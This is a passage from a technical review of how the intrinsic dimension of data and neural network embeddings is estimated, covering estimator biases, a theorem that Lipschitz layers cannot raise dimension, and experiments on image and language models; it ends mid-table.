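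Using more distant neighbours reduces the effect of noise but makes the estimate more sensitive to curvature, which can raise or lower it. By the sphere formula above, the estimate is too high for a circle (d = 1), where the second factor is greater than 1. It is correct for an ordinary globe (d = 2), where the factor is exactly 1, and too low in higher dimensions, where the factor is less than 1. For a rolled-up sheet, the estimate rises above 2 when a neighbourhood reaches the next turn of the roll, because it then contains points in a third direction. Binnie and colleagues found the Levina–Bickel estimator fairly robust to gentle curvature. On bowl-shaped and saddle-shaped surfaces, its estimates fell only slightly as the curvature or k increased, while local PCA did much worse.

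A good estimate needs a range of scales that are large compared with the noise and small compared with the radius of curvature. With sparse data, there may be no such range.

Uneven density biases the estimators because they are built as if the count of neighbours grew only according to dimension. Around a dense spot, the count within distance r grows more slowly than r^d, where d is the true dimension, so the estimate is too low. Around a sparse spot, the count grows faster and the estimate is too high. A steady slope in density causes little bias, since the extra points on one side offset the missing ones on the other. One of the hardest shapes in the benchmark was ten-dimensional, with uneven density and curvature, and most estimators would need far more than 5,000 points to handle it.

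Clusters are an extreme case of uneven density. Suppose embeddings form clusters of ten points, separated by gaps at least ten times as wide as a cluster. With k = 20, nine of a point's 20 neighbours are in its own cluster, and each contributes a log ratio of at least log 10, or 2.3. The average of the 19 log ratios is at least 1.09, so the Levina–Bickel estimate is below 1, whatever the dimension inside the clusters. TwoNN would still estimate the dimension inside the clusters. This matters for embeddings because networks trained to classify tend to group inputs of the same class.

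### Images with a known number of inputs

Spheres and rolled-up sheets are much simpler than photographs. In 2021, Pope and colleagues devised a more realistic test using BigGAN, a network that turns 128 random numbers into an image. They fixed most of the numbers at zero and let the rest vary. The number of free inputs is an upper limit on the dimension of the resulting images, because a network of this kind cannot raise the dimension of its input. For each number of free inputs, they generated 10,000 pictures of basenji dogs and applied the Levina–Bickel estimator with the corrected average.

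| Free inputs | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 2.6 | 4.1 | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| 8 | 6.1 | 9.3 | 11.1 | 11.8 |
| 16 | 10.5 | 15.7 | 18.2 | 19.0 |
| 32 | 16.0 | 23.5 | 27.1 | 27.9 |
| 64 | 20.0 | 28.7 | 32.1 | 31.9 |
| 128 | 20.0 | 28.5 | 31.7 | 31.3 |

Some of the estimates are clearly too high, since images made from 8 free inputs cannot have 11.8 dimensions. The estimates rise with the number of free inputs up to 64, but they are about the same for 128 inputs as for 64. Sparse sampling is probably not the only reason, because spheres of 64 and 128 dimensions would still give different estimates. The generator may also respond so weakly to some inputs that they add almost no visible variation. The true dimension can be lower than the number of free inputs. With 10 free inputs, the estimates for images of basenjis were near 10, but those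 for images of coffee stayed below 10 at every k, which Pope and colleagues took as a sign that the coffee images do not use all ten.

They attributed the rise with k to a known bias of the estimator at large k, but the cause appears to be simpler. The estimates are nearly proportional to (k − 2)/(k − 1), which is 0.5 for k = 3 and 0.95 for k = 20. Dividing the estimates for 16 inputs by this factor changes their range from 10.5–19.0 to 20.1–21.0, which removes nearly all of the dependence on k. Only a plain average of local estimates needs this factor, but the calculation presumably applied it to the corrected average too. If so, the overestimates are larger than the reported values show, with 8 inputs giving about 12 at every k.

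Pope and colleagues then measured seven real datasets: handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN), faces (CelebA) and four collections of everyday photographs.

| Dataset | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 7 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
| SVHN | 9 | 14 | 18 | 19 |
| CIFAR-100 | 11 | 18 | 22 | 23 |
| CelebA | 9 | 17 | 24 | 26 |
| CIFAR-10 | 13 | 21 | 25 | 26 |
| MS-COCO | 22 | 33 | 37 | 36 |
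| ImageNet | 26 | 38 | 43 | 43 |

Dividing by the same factor would change the range for ImageNet from 26–43 to 45–52. The order of the datasets is more stable than the estimates. Pope and colleagues wrote that the order does not depend on k, which is almost right, although CelebA moves from below CIFAR-100 to above it. When they shrank the images to 32 × 32 pixels and used only two classes at a time, the estimate for ImageNet fell to 15–22, but MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet still came in that order.

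Changing the estimator did change the order of the datasets. TwoNN gave 15 for MNIST, 11 for CIFAR-10, 9 for CIFAR-100 and 7 for SVHN, which ranked handwritten digits as the most complex. Pope and colleagues took this as evidence against TwoNN, which had also greatly overestimated the dimension of the basenji images with ten free inputs. That is reasonable, but the ranking can't be checked directly because the true dimension of real images is unknown.

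Two further tests changed the dimension of existing images. In the first, the experimenters applied between zero and four kinds of transformation, such as rotation and scaling, to pictures of letters. The estimate at k = 5 was 3.2 with no transformations and rose to 5.9, 7.8, 8.8 and 9.4 as each kind was added. In the second, they added random noise with a chosen number of dimensions to CIFAR-10. The estimate at k = 5 was 27.6 with 256 dimensions of noise and 197 with 2,560. Both are less than an eighth of the true dimension, but the estimate rose with every increase in the number of noise dimensions.

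Pope and colleagues also found that intrinsic dimension affects learning. A network trained to tell basenjis from beagles in generated images needed more examples when more of the image generator's inputs were allowed to vary. Making the images larger had little effect on the number of examples needed.

### Two proposals from 2026

Some newer methods try to cancel the bias instead of avoiding it. DANCo (2014) uses both the distances to a point's neighbours and the angles between the directions to them. The angles between random directions cluster more tightly around 90 degrees as the dimension rises, so their spread indicates the dimension. Estimates from angles tend to be too high where estimates from distances are too low. For each candidate dimension, DANCo also simulates a ball with as many points as the data, then picks the dimension whose simulated distances and angles best match the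 real ones. The simulated points are as sparse as the real ones, so the bias largely cancels if the data resemble a ball.

In *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle*, Huang, Chen and Chung (2026) separately scored how well the distances match and how well the angles match, so readers can see which of the two determines the result. They also changed both parts. For distances, they replaced DANCo's ratio, which involves the first neighbour, with a GRIDE ratio of more distant neighbours. On 24 shapes with noise equal to 40% of the typical spacing between neighbours, this cut the average error from 27.7% to 17.6%.

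They matched the spread of the angles but ignored differences in the average direction, which can change for reasons unrelated to dimension. They tested this on a 70-dimensional Gaussian cloud in which they multiplied each point's distance from the centre by a random factor, since real embeddings often vary in length similarly. The original DANCo matching estimated the dimension as 22.8, and the new version estimated it as 66.7. When they divided out the random factors, the original matching gave 71.9, which confirms that the variation in length had caused the error.

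The same choice makes a large difference for real networks. Huang and colleagues applied both versions of the angle matching to four image networks. At the layer where the new version's estimate peaked, the original's estimate was 100 to 214 dimensions lower. Nobody knows the true dimension there, so we can't tell which version is closer, but the gap shows that two carefully calibrated methods can differ widely on the same embeddings.

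Hadfield developed the Patnaik–Pearson dimension from TwoNN and other researchers' work on the eigenvalues of trained weight matrices, while asking what intrinsic dimension the token embeddings of the language model BERT have. Hadfield also notes that TwoNN underestimates on synthetic data of known dimension. The new measure models the data as a Gaussian cloud with a different spread along each axis. The squared distance between two points is then a weighted sum of squared normal variables, whose distribution is hard to work with. The statisticians Patnaik and Pearson had approximated such sums with a simpler distribution, the chi-squared, whose "degrees of freedom" act as an effective number of axes. Matching the mean and variance, as Patnaik did, makes this number equal to the participation ratio, so curvature can inflate it, as it does other linear measures.

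In return, the Patnaik–Pearson dimension is easier to analyse. Hadfield wants an estimator to give exactly m when a cloud of points varies equally along m axes and not at all along the others. TwoNN fails this basic requirement in high dimensions. Hadfield also proves limits on how the Patnaik–Pearson dimension changes when a large random weight matrix multiplies the data. For example, if the data and the matrix each have a dimension equal to half the number of coordinates, the dimension of the product is on average between a quarter and a half of the number of coordinates. In two language models, BERT-base and a small distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, the measure fell from layer to layer. Earlier studies also reported falling dimensions, but the true dimension was unknown in those studies too, so the agreement is weak evidence that the measure is accurate.

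### Which comparisons survive the errors

Rankings are more reliable than absolute values, as long as the number of points, the estimator and the scale are the same. In the tests by Pope and colleagues, the estimate nearly always rose with the number of free inputs, transformations or noise dimensions, even when the values were far off. The ranking still needs checking with a second estimator, because TwoNN ranked the image datasets in a different order. Binnie and colleagues also recommend trying several estimators and a range of settings.

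Small differences between estimates are weak evidence of different dimensions, even under matched conditions, since a sphere and a set of rotations with the same dimension gave different estimates. The bias also grows with dimension, which compresses high estimates, so two models with estimates of 34 and 36 could have true dimensions several units further apart. Agreement at 5 is therefore better evidence of equal dimension than agreement at 30, especially when the estimates come from only a few thousand inputs.

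## What a network can and cannot do to dimension

Dimension estimates usually rise through a network's early layers and fall in later ones. Schulte and Rügamer argue that the true dimension cannot rise, so even the direction of change is wrong in the early layers. This would be an error under favorable conditions, since a comparison within a single network can keep the inputs, the number of points and the method the same.

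### Layers cannot add dimensions

A function f is Lipschitz if there is some fixed number L such that, for any two inputs x and x′,

$$\|f(x)-f(x')\| \le L\,\|x-x'\|.$$

A Lipschitz map can stretch distances by at most a factor of L. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) explains that the smallest such L for a linear layer is the largest singular value of its weight matrix. For ReLU, a common operation that replaces negative numbers with zero, L is 1. The constants of successive layers multiply, so ten layers that each stretch distances at most threefold can together stretch them at most 59,049-fold. The theorem holds for any finite L, even one this large.

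The proof is short. Let μ be the distribution of the inputs to a layer, ν the distribution of its outputs, and y = f(x). Every input within distance ρ of x lands within distance Lρ of y, so the output ball holds at least as much of the data as the input ball. Take logarithms of both shares and divide by log(Lρ). This is negative when ρ is small, so the inequality reverses:

$$\frac{\log \nu(B(y,L\rho))}{\log(L\rho)} \;\le\; \frac{\log \mu(B(x,\rho))}{\log L + \log \rho}.$$

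As ρ shrinks to zero, log ρ goes to minus infinity and the constant log L becomes negligible by comparison. The left side becomes the pointwise dimension of the outputs and the right side that of the inputs. A layer can therefore fold a two-dimensional sheet or collapse it to a line, but it cannot turn the sheet into a three-dimensional solid.

Schulte and Rügamer also prove this for the Hausdorff dimension, which comes from covering a set with ever smaller pieces and adding up their diameters, each raised to a power s. The dimension is the value of s at which this total drops from infinity to zero. A map with Lipschitz constant L multiplies each diameter by at most L and the total by at most L^s, so a total of zero stays zero and the dimension cannot increase.

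A map that is continuous but not Lipschitz can raise dimension. *Dimension and measure for generic continuous images* (Balka, Farkas and colleagues, 2012) shows that almost every continuous map from a compact, uncountable set into n-dimensional space produces an image of dimension n, however small the set's own dimension. ("Almost every" has a technical meaning here, because the space of functions is infinite-dimensional.) The maps that raise dimension stretch some very small distances by unlimited factors, which Lipschitz maps cannot do.

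The theorem also covers data on several separate manifolds, because it applies to each one. Schulte and Rügamer checked whether mixing classes might explain why the estimates conflict with the theorem. They ran TwoNN separately on each of the seven largest ImageNet classes, using 500 images per class, in several image networks. The estimates still rose through the early layers. They conclude that the estimates are "not at all indicative" of the underlying dimension, because even their bias varies from layer to layer.

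### Self-attention and normalisation

In a transformer, self-attention mixes information between tokens. Each token's new vector is a weighted average of linear transforms of all the tokens' vectors, with weights that depend on dot products between them. Kim and colleagues proved that self-attention is not Lipschitz if the inputs can be arbitrarily large. A token whose vector is zero gives every token equal weight. Moving that vector slightly away from zero shifts the weights, and the output changes faster the more widely the other vectors are spread. Since their spread has no limit, no single Lipschitz constant works for all inputs.

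In practice the inputs are bounded. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023) point out in *How Smooth Is Attention?* that transformers normalise vectors before self-attention, which keeps them inside a ball whose radius depends only on the trained parameters. Within such a ball, L grows at most like the square root of the number of tokens. When they ran real text through the language models BERT and GPT-2, they measured growth closer to the fourth root, so a text 16 times as long would roughly double L.

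The theorem does not need this limit. Its proof uses only small balls around a point, so the map only has to be Lipschitz near each point. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) confirms that standard self-attention meets this condition. Schulte and Rügamer list top-k gating, which sends an input to only a few parts of a network, as another exception because it is discontinuous. But top-k gating divides the inputs into finitely many regions. If the network is Lipschitz on each region, the Hausdorff dimension of the whole output is the largest of the dimensions of the regions' outputs, which cannot exceed that of the input.

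Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates and divides by their standard deviation, which can be close to zero. *LipsFormer* (2023) describes it as not Lipschitz for this reason, while Schulte and Rügamer list it as Lipschitz. The disagreement comes from a small constant ε that most implementations add to the variance before taking the square root. *The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks* (2025) derives a limit of 1/√ε on how much layer normalisation can stretch distances, which is about 316 for the common setting ε = 0.00001. The theorem therefore holds for ordinary networks, although some of their layers can stretch distances a great deal.

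### Token sequences have dimension zero

For language models, Schulte and Rügamer give a simpler argument that does not use Lipschitz maps. A model has a finite vocabulary and each prompt has finite length, so the set of possible prompts is countable (its members can be put in a numbered list). Each prompt and position gives one vector per layer, so the set of possible vectors is also countable, and any countable set has Hausdorff dimension zero.

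The pointwise dimension is zero too. Suppose a particular vector occurs with probability c > 0. Every ball around it, however small, then has probability at least c. As the ball shrinks, the numerator in the definition of pointwise dimension stays between log c and zero while the denominator goes to minus infinity, so the ratio goes to zero.

This makes the non-increase theorem trivial for language models, because the dimension is zero in every layer. By this standard, any positive estimate is wrong, whether the estimates rise from 10 to 20 between layers or fall from 20 to 10. The result mainly shows that the dimension in the exact limit is not the quantity of interest for language embeddings.

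Digital images are also finite in number, but Schulte and Rügamer think the same proof should not apply to them. They regard pixel values as a rounded record of light, which varies continuously. One image can be blended smoothly into another, whereas there is nothing halfway between two words. Treating images as continuous is a reasonable choice about what to count as the data, but it does not reflect a mathematical difference between image and text files. A stored image has finitely many possible values, as does any embedding stored with finite precision. Getting a nonzero dimension for either requires measuring it at distances that stay above zero or assuming a continuous source behind the data.

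### Why the estimates rise

If the estimates do not follow the true dimension, something else must make them rise and fall. Schulte and Rügamer looked for the cause in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B, three language models with about seven or eight billion parameters each. They ran 10,000 prompts from Wikipedia through each model, took the last token's vector at every layer, and used GRIDE with ranks from (1, 2) to (32, 64) to estimate the dimension. The estimates rose in the early layers of all three models.

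Neighbours moved farther apart from layer to layer, and in the early layers the near and far neighbours moved by similar amounts. Adding the same amount to two distances brings their ratio closer to 1, which raises the estimated dimension. For example, median neighbour distances of 1 and 1.1 give a dimension of about 7. If both grow by 1, to 2 and 2.1, the estimate rises to about 14. In later layers the far neighbours moved away slightly faster than the near ones, and the estimates fell.

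They then tested several explanations for the growing distances:

- **Ambient dimension.** Points tend to be farther apart in spaces with more coordinates, but every layer they compared had 4,096.
- **Cosine similarity.** Vectors for different prompts might turn to point in different directions. The average cosine similarity hardly changed across layers, however, staying around 0.2 in Llama and Mistral and around 0.8 in Pythia.
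- **Vector length.** The average length grew through the hidden layers in a pattern much like that of the neighbour distances. Schulte and Rügamer suggest that the models move the last token's vector into different regions to record what distinguishes each prompt.

The dimension estimates depend on whether the vectors spread out more in some directions than in others. Vector length can explain the distances, but it can't explain the estimates on its own, because they stay the same when every vector grows by the same factor. Length also fails to explain the estimates in convolutional image networks, where Schulte and Rügamer found that vectors tended to get shorter through the layers even though the estimates rose early on.

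Eigenvalue entropy is higher when the variance is spread over more axes. It rose strongly in the early layers and fell in later ones, closely following the GRIDE estimates of intrinsic dimension. The two curves also resembled each other in convolutional networks and vision transformers. Unlike dimension, entropy can rise under a Lipschitz map. For example, such a map can turn a circle into a closed curve whose variance is spread equally over 100 axes, although both curves are one-dimensional.

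Schulte and Rügamer therefore propose reading the estimates as a measure of how evenly the variance is spread over straight directions. Their evidence is that the curves for the two measures are similar, but something else could drive both. The spiral tests also showed that the two measures clearly differ on densely sampled curved data. They may agree in networks because the samples are sparse. When even the nearest neighbours are far apart, a neighbour-based estimate reflects the overall shape of the cloud, which the eigenvalues also describe.

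### Small variations at a finite scale

The theorem is correct, but it describes balls of vanishing size, and no estimator can measure dimension at that scale. For example, if 100 points lie on a strip 1 unit long and 0.001 units wide, neighbours are typically several times farther apart than the strip is wide, so TwoNN gives about 1. If a linear layer then stretches the width a thousandfold, the strip becomes a square and the estimate rises to about 2. The true dimension was 2 before and after the stretch, and the layer only made the second direction large enough to detect.

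Real layers can magnify faint variations. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) describes a construction in which layer normalisation with ε = 0 turns a value of ±δ, however small, into ±1. A positive ε limits the magnification, but a limit of 316 in one layer is still large enough for faint variations to become visible.

The inequality in the proof gives only a weak guarantee at ordinary distances. With L = 1,000 and ρ = 10⁻⁶, its right side can be twice the input dimension. The excess falls to 11% only at ρ = 10⁻³⁰, and a ten-dimensional set about one unit across would need around 10³⁰⁰ points to have neighbours that close together. A rising estimate therefore doesn't contradict the theorem, but it can't be evidence that the true dimension has risen.

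The number of points matters for the same reason. *Derivation of the Sample-Size Scaling of TWO-NN Intrinsic-Dimension Estimates* (Capelli, 2026) simulated alanine dipeptide, a small molecule, and described each configuration by the distances between its ten heavy atoms. Ten atoms have 30 coordinates, and subtracting six for the position and orientation of the whole molecule leaves a true dimension of 24. TwoNN estimated 7.6 from 100 configurations and 15.6 from 200,000, and the estimate was still rising.

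Capelli worked out how fast this error should shrink. For N points on a smooth d-dimensional set, the typical distance between neighbours is proportional to N^(−1/d). Errors proportional to that distance cancel between opposite directions, so the leading error from curvature and uneven density is proportional to its square, N^(−2/d). For d = 24, that is N^(−1/12), so halving the error takes 4,096 times as many points. Fits with one, two and three correction terms extrapolated to 24.8, 23.5 and 25.3, all within 6% of the true value.

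One could apply the same extrapolation to each layer of a network and check whether the limiting dimension never rises from one layer to the next, as the theorem requires. That would be a much better test than comparing raw estimates. But it might not work on embeddings, because Capelli's formula assumes a smooth set, and edges or separate clusters change the corrections. Noise also adds a term that grows with N and eventually drives the estimate towards the number of coordinates.

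### Whether a dimension at one scale is useful

An estimate of dimension that depends on scale can still be useful. *Dimension Estimation Using Random Connection Models* (2017) lets the user choose the scale, since a dataset can have different dimensions at different scales. *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures* (2017) studies how quickly a sample comes to resemble the distribution it was drawn from. When the dimension varies with scale, the resemblance can improve much faster at small sample sizes than the limiting dimension would suggest. A hundred points cover the thin strip about as well as they would cover a line, so the coarse dimension is more useful than the true one to someone with a hundred examples.

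A definition of dimension can also include the scale of measurement. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) counts the singular values of a layer's Jacobian that exceed a threshold ε. The Jacobian is the matrix that describes how the layer's output responds to small changes in the network's input. As ε goes to zero, the count approaches the true dimension of the layer's output. At a fixed ε, the count can rise from layer to layer when the network amplifies small variations. Stating ε lets readers see which threshold produced the count.

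However, different models have no common unit of distance. Using the same number of inputs matches the neighbours by rank, but doesn't show whether two models have made the same variations large. The strip and the square contain exactly the same information, yet their estimates differ by a factor of two. Later layers could also undo or magnify the difference. This may be why an experiment in *Understanding Generalization from Embedding Dimension and Distributional Convergence* (2026) records, for each hidden layer of a digit classifier, both the intrinsic dimension of its embeddings and a bound on how much the remaining layers can stretch them.

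In the tests on generated images, estimates rose when more inputs were free to vary, so the estimators can detect real differences in the data. "Not at all indicative" therefore seems too strong as a general verdict on them. Schulte and Rügamer do rule out interpreting a rise between layers as new dimensions. Huang and colleagues accept this and treat their layer curves as descriptions of geometry. They found similar rises and falls with three estimators in four image networks, so the shape of the curves is not specific to TwoNN.

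Schulte and Rügamer also suggest that, at minimum, a future estimator's estimates should never rise from one layer to the next. This test may be too strict for finite samples. To pass it on the strip, an estimator would have to detect a width of 0.001 before the layer magnified it, which takes tens of thousands of points instead of 100.

### Maps that preserve dimension

Dimension stays exactly the same if a map also has a lower limit on how much it shrinks distances. Such a map is bi-Lipschitz, meaning that for some L ≥ 1,

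$$\frac{1}{L}\|x-x'\| \;\le\; \|f(x)-f(x')\| \;\le\; L\,\|x-x'\|.$$

The lower limit prevents two inputs from mapping to the same output, so f has an inverse, which is also Lipschitz. By the theorem, neither f nor its inverse can raise the dimension, so f preserves it. Examples include rotations and other invertible linear maps, such as the one that turned the strip into a square.

Some network layers also satisfy a two-sided bound on distances. Many networks use residual blocks, which add a computed change g(x) to their input x. If g has a Lipschitz constant c below 1, the block multiplies every distance by a factor between 1 − c and 1 + c. Kim and colleagues used this condition to build an invertible form of self-attention. Ordinary networks don't guarantee it, and ReLU can send many inputs to the same output, so Schulte and Rügamer consider the two-sided result of minor relevance.

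Smooth maps do not usually reduce the dimension of data. Hunt, Sauer and Yorke's *Prevalence* shows that if a compact set has Hausdorff dimension d, almost every smooth map into a space with at least d coordinates preserves that dimension. A layer with 4,096 coordinates easily meets this condition for 30-dimensional data. But trained networks are not typical smooth maps. Training may favour the exceptional maps that discard variation, some architectures are designed to remove rotations of the input, and ReLU networks are not smooth.

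Even so, two networks' embeddings could have the same true dimension without the networks representing the data in similar ways. If both networks are smooth and preserve the dimension of their inputs, their embeddings will have the same true dimension as the evaluation data, whatever the networks have learned. A difference in true dimension would be more informative, because at least one network must have discarded information about the inputs.

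### Changing the coordinates but not the outputs

The coordinates of a hidden layer are partly arbitrary, because one can rotate the layer's vectors and adjust the neighbouring weights so that the network still gives the same output for every input. A rotation leaves all distances and covariance eigenvalues unchanged, so TwoNN, Levina–Bickel, GRIDE and the participation ratio give the same result. *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (Karasan, 2026) shows that another popular way of counting dimensions gives a different result after a rotation.

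Parallel analysis is a method for choosing how many principal components to keep. It shuffles the values of each coordinate separately across the data points, which destroys correlations but keeps each coordinate's variance. It then keeps the leading components whose eigenvalues exceed nearly all of those from the shuffled data. Rotating the data can change how many components are kept, because it changes the variances of the individual coordinates, and therefore the shuffled data, while the real eigenvalues stay the same.

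Karasan gives an example with points that vary along a single line. If the line runs along one coordinate axis, shuffling changes nothing important, so the real eigenvalue does not exceed the shuffled ones and the count is 0. If a rotation points the line in the direction (2/3, 2/3, −1/3), shuffling breaks the correlation between the three coordinates, so the count is 1 with the usual 95% cutoff and at least 40 points.

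Karasan applied five such transformations to five language models with roughly 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters. The transformed models chose the same output tokens as the originals in the verification runs. Karasan then counted the components in the token embeddings of passages from three question-answering datasets. In the median comparison, the count changed for 79% of passages. Most changes were small, with a median of 2 components on counts of about 39.

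The full procedure also rescaled each coordinate to equal variance, and rotation affects this rescaling. Karasan therefore ran a control that only subtracted the mean, so that rotation could not change the real eigenvalues. The count still changed for 1,141 of 1,200 passages. Repeating the original procedure with a new random seed changed only 74 of 1,200 counts, so random shuffling was not the main cause.

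Karasan also used the selected components to judge whether a passage contained the evidence needed to answer a question, and in the median comparison, 26% of these judgements changed after the transformation. Two alternative scores that depend only on dot products changed by less than one ten-millionth and distinguished the passages about as well.

These results do not undermine nearest-neighbour estimators that use Euclidean distances between the original vectors. If researchers first rescale each coordinate to equal variance, however, TwoNN also depends on the choice of coordinates, because rotating the vectors before rescaling changes the resulting distances.

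Rescaling a network's weights can also affect TwoNN, without any such preprocessing. Suppose we multiply a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by 1,000 and divide its outgoing weights by 1,000. The network's outputs stay the same, because multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, but the unit's coordinate in the hidden layer becomes a thousand times larger. As with the strip, this can change the estimate but not the true dimension. Two networks that compute the same function can therefore have different estimated dimensions in the same hidden layer.

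## Experiments that change the data

Changing only the data helps separate its effect on the estimated dimension from those of the architecture and the weights. In most such experiments, researchers keep a trained network fixed and give it new inputs. In others, they train the same architecture on different data, and it then matters whether they measure all the resulting networks on the same inputs.

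### Noise added to photographs

Shen, Havrilla and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers for Learning on Noisy and Task-Level Manifolds*, added random noise to ImageNet validation images and ran them through an already trained vision transformer, so only the evaluation data changed. They applied the Levina–Bickel estimator with k = 30 to the pixels and embeddings of batches of 4,096 images and averaged the results. An image has 224 × 224 pixels in three colours, and the transformer turns it into 196 vectors of 768 coordinates each. Both come to 150,528 numbers, so a difference between the two estimates can't be due to the ambient dimension.

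Without noise, the estimated intrinsic dimension was about 25 for both the pixels and the embeddings. As the noise grew, the estimate rose quickly for the pixels but stayed about the same for the embeddings. Shen and colleagues call this a denoising effect and say other kinds of network may have it too.

The simplest explanation is that the noise moves each embedding by much less than the distance to its neighbours. The true dimension of the embeddings probably rises a lot, because a smooth network rarely removes a variation completely, but the variation along the new directions is too small to detect at this scale. A constant estimate also doesn't prove that the embeddings stayed in place, since noise could have moved them all onto a different set with the same dimension. Measuring how far each embedding moved when its image became noisy would settle the question.

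Shen and colleagues ran the experiment to support a theorem about learning from noisy data. They assume that each input lies near a d-dimensional manifold and that the correct output depends only on the closest point on the manifold. The squared error of the best-fitting transformer then shrinks at a rate that depends on d, even though the noise fills every dimension of the surrounding space. The theorem doesn't guarantee that ordinary training finds that transformer, so the experiment provides a separate check on a real network.

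They repeated the measurement on a single class, water buffalo. The estimate was about 15 for the images and 18 for the embeddings, and noise again raised only the image estimate. The true dimension can't rise from 15 to 18 inside the network, by the non-increase theorem, so the gap must come from errors in the estimates. Both estimates may also be rough, since ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class. If the water buffalo images came from that set, 30 neighbours would be more than half of them.

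### Sentences with fewer free choices

*Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime* (Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2024) varies the number of independent choices in a sentence. These choices matter for the network's task, whereas noise mostly does not. The sentences come from a 17-word English template with 12 open slots, such as a nationality, a job, a colour and an animal, each with its own list of 50 words.

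Lee and colleagues filled all 12 slots independently in the basic version. In the other versions, they tied neighbouring slots in groups of two, three or four, which left six, four or three independent choices. With groups of three, for example, "strong", "Thai" and "doctor" always appear together. The sentences keep the same length, word order and word frequencies, so only the number of possible combinations changes. They ran 10,000 sentences of each kind through language models from the Pythia, Llama and Mistral families, again changing only the evaluation data, and applied TwoNN to the last token's vectors.

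The estimated dimension fell as the number of independent choices fell, and this held at every layer of the three Pythia models plotted in detail. By the end of training, the estimate was about 25 higher with 12 choices than with three. The estimate for 12 choices must therefore have been above 25, more than twice the number of slots. It may still be correct, because one slot can account for several dimensions. Fifty jobs, for example, can differ in pay, danger, education and much else, and fifty points can span up to 49 dimensions.

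The comparison also mixes scales, because TwoNN compares very similar sentences when there are three free choices and mostly different ones when there are 12. Three choices allow only 50³ = 125,000 different sentences. Each sentence has 147 variants that differ in a single group of words, and a sample of 10,000 contains about 12 of them. With 12 choices there are about 2.4 × 10²⁰ sentences, and even the most similar pairs in the sample typically share only three or four of their 12 chosen words. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a manifold isn't strictly defined for such discrete data, and ask instead which dimension the estimator would give if the points had come from one.

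### Scrambled text

Lee and colleagues also shuffled the words within each sentence, which destroys its meaning but keeps its vocabulary. The neighbour-based TwoNN estimate collapsed to a low range, but the linear dimension (the number of principal components that explain 99% of the variance) rose. They conclude that the neighbour-based dimension reflects meaning and the linear dimension reflects superficial variety.

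As further evidence, they compared both measures with each dataset's size after gzip compression. In most of the models, the linear dimension correlated strongly with the compressed size and the TwoNN estimate did not. But each correlation uses only eight datasets, four of them shuffled. Shuffling makes text harder to compress and lowers the TwoNN estimate, so it could hide a positive relationship between compressed size and the TwoNN estimate among the four unshuffled datasets.

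Shuffling also changes the last word, which is the one measured. In the original sentences it is always one of 50 jobs, but after shuffling it can be almost any word in the template. More varied last words could raise the linear dimension without any change in how the model handles meaning.

An earlier experiment avoids this problem. In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) took 20-word sequences from novels, Wikipedia and the Pile, a mixed collection. The sequences could end anywhere, so the last word already varied. For the control, they shuffled each whole collection before cutting it into sequences. On normal text, the estimates in all five language models rose to a peak, in the early-to-middle layers of four models and somewhat later in the fifth. On shuffled text, the estimates for the same models, with the same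 weights, stayed low throughout.

Cheng and colleagues used GRIDE and chose the neighbour rank k separately for normal and shuffled text, taking the value at which the estimate was most stable. The two values were equal in only three of the 15 combinations of model and text collection. For Llama on novels, k was 32 for normal text and 128 for shuffled text. These differences probably don't explain why the peak was higher on normal text, because it was higher even where the two values were equal, and doubling or halving k on normal text changed the estimates very little.

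Two further results suggest that the peak depends on what the models have learned. The peak grew during Pythia's training, with the evaluation text held fixed. It was also lower for the novels than for the other two collections in every model. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the novels, which were all in lower case, were less like the training data.

### The same words in a different structure

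The sentences in the template experiment differed in how many choices they contained. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena* (Baroni, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) keeps that number the same in its main comparison, which uses 50,000 generated pairs of four-clause sentences. One sentence in each pair joins the clauses with "and", while the other nests them with "that", as in "Quinn is rejoicing that the driver is faltering" (shortened here to two clauses). The two sets differ only in the connecting word, so both contain exactly the same number of possibilities.

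Even so, the TwoNN estimate was higher for the nested sentences in all six language models. The two curves overlapped in the early layers and usually separated around the layers where the estimate for ordinary text peaks. The evaluation data changed by only one repeated word, so the difference must come from how the models process the sentences. A nested sentence specifies what Quinn is rejoicing about, and representing that link may require extra features.

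The effect was strong when four clauses were nested, weaker with three, and slight or absent with two. Joining the clauses with "or" gave a lower estimate than nesting them, though usually a higher one than joining them with "and".

Baroni and colleagues tested two other contrasts:

- **Interrupted sentences.** "The potters that the politicians advised were waiting" is harder for people to follow than "The politicians advised the potters that were waiting". The harder kind had the higher estimate up to about the usual peak. After that the curves merged, and in four of the six models they crossed. One possible reason is that the easier sentence ends inside a nested clause, which is where the measured token sits.
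- **Ambiguous sentences.** In "the friend of the mother who gave birth", either person could have given birth, whereas "the boy of the mother" leaves only one possibility. The ambiguous sentences tended to have slightly higher estimates throughout the network. Their nouns also differed from those in the unambiguous sentences, so this comparison is less well controlled.

In each contrast, the more complex sentences were also harder for the models to predict. That difficulty alone can't explain their higher estimates, because shuffled text is much harder to predict and has lower estimates. Text length also affects the estimates. The highest came from 100-word passages of ordinary text, followed by the four-clause sentences, so comparing two models on texts of different lengths would be misleading.

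### Different training images

Konz and Mazurowski (2024), in *Pre-processing and Compression*, trained three VGGs and three ResNets on four natural and seven medical image datasets. Every task had two classes, such as scans with and without a tumour, and the main results used 1,750 training images per task. They estimated the intrinsic dimension at each layer with the Levina–Bickel estimator (k = 20), then recorded the highest estimate and its relative depth, where 0 is the input and 1 is the output.

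They measured each network on its own training images, so the training and evaluation data changed together. The table gives averages over the six networks.

| Training images | Peak estimate | Relative depth of peak |
|---|---|---|
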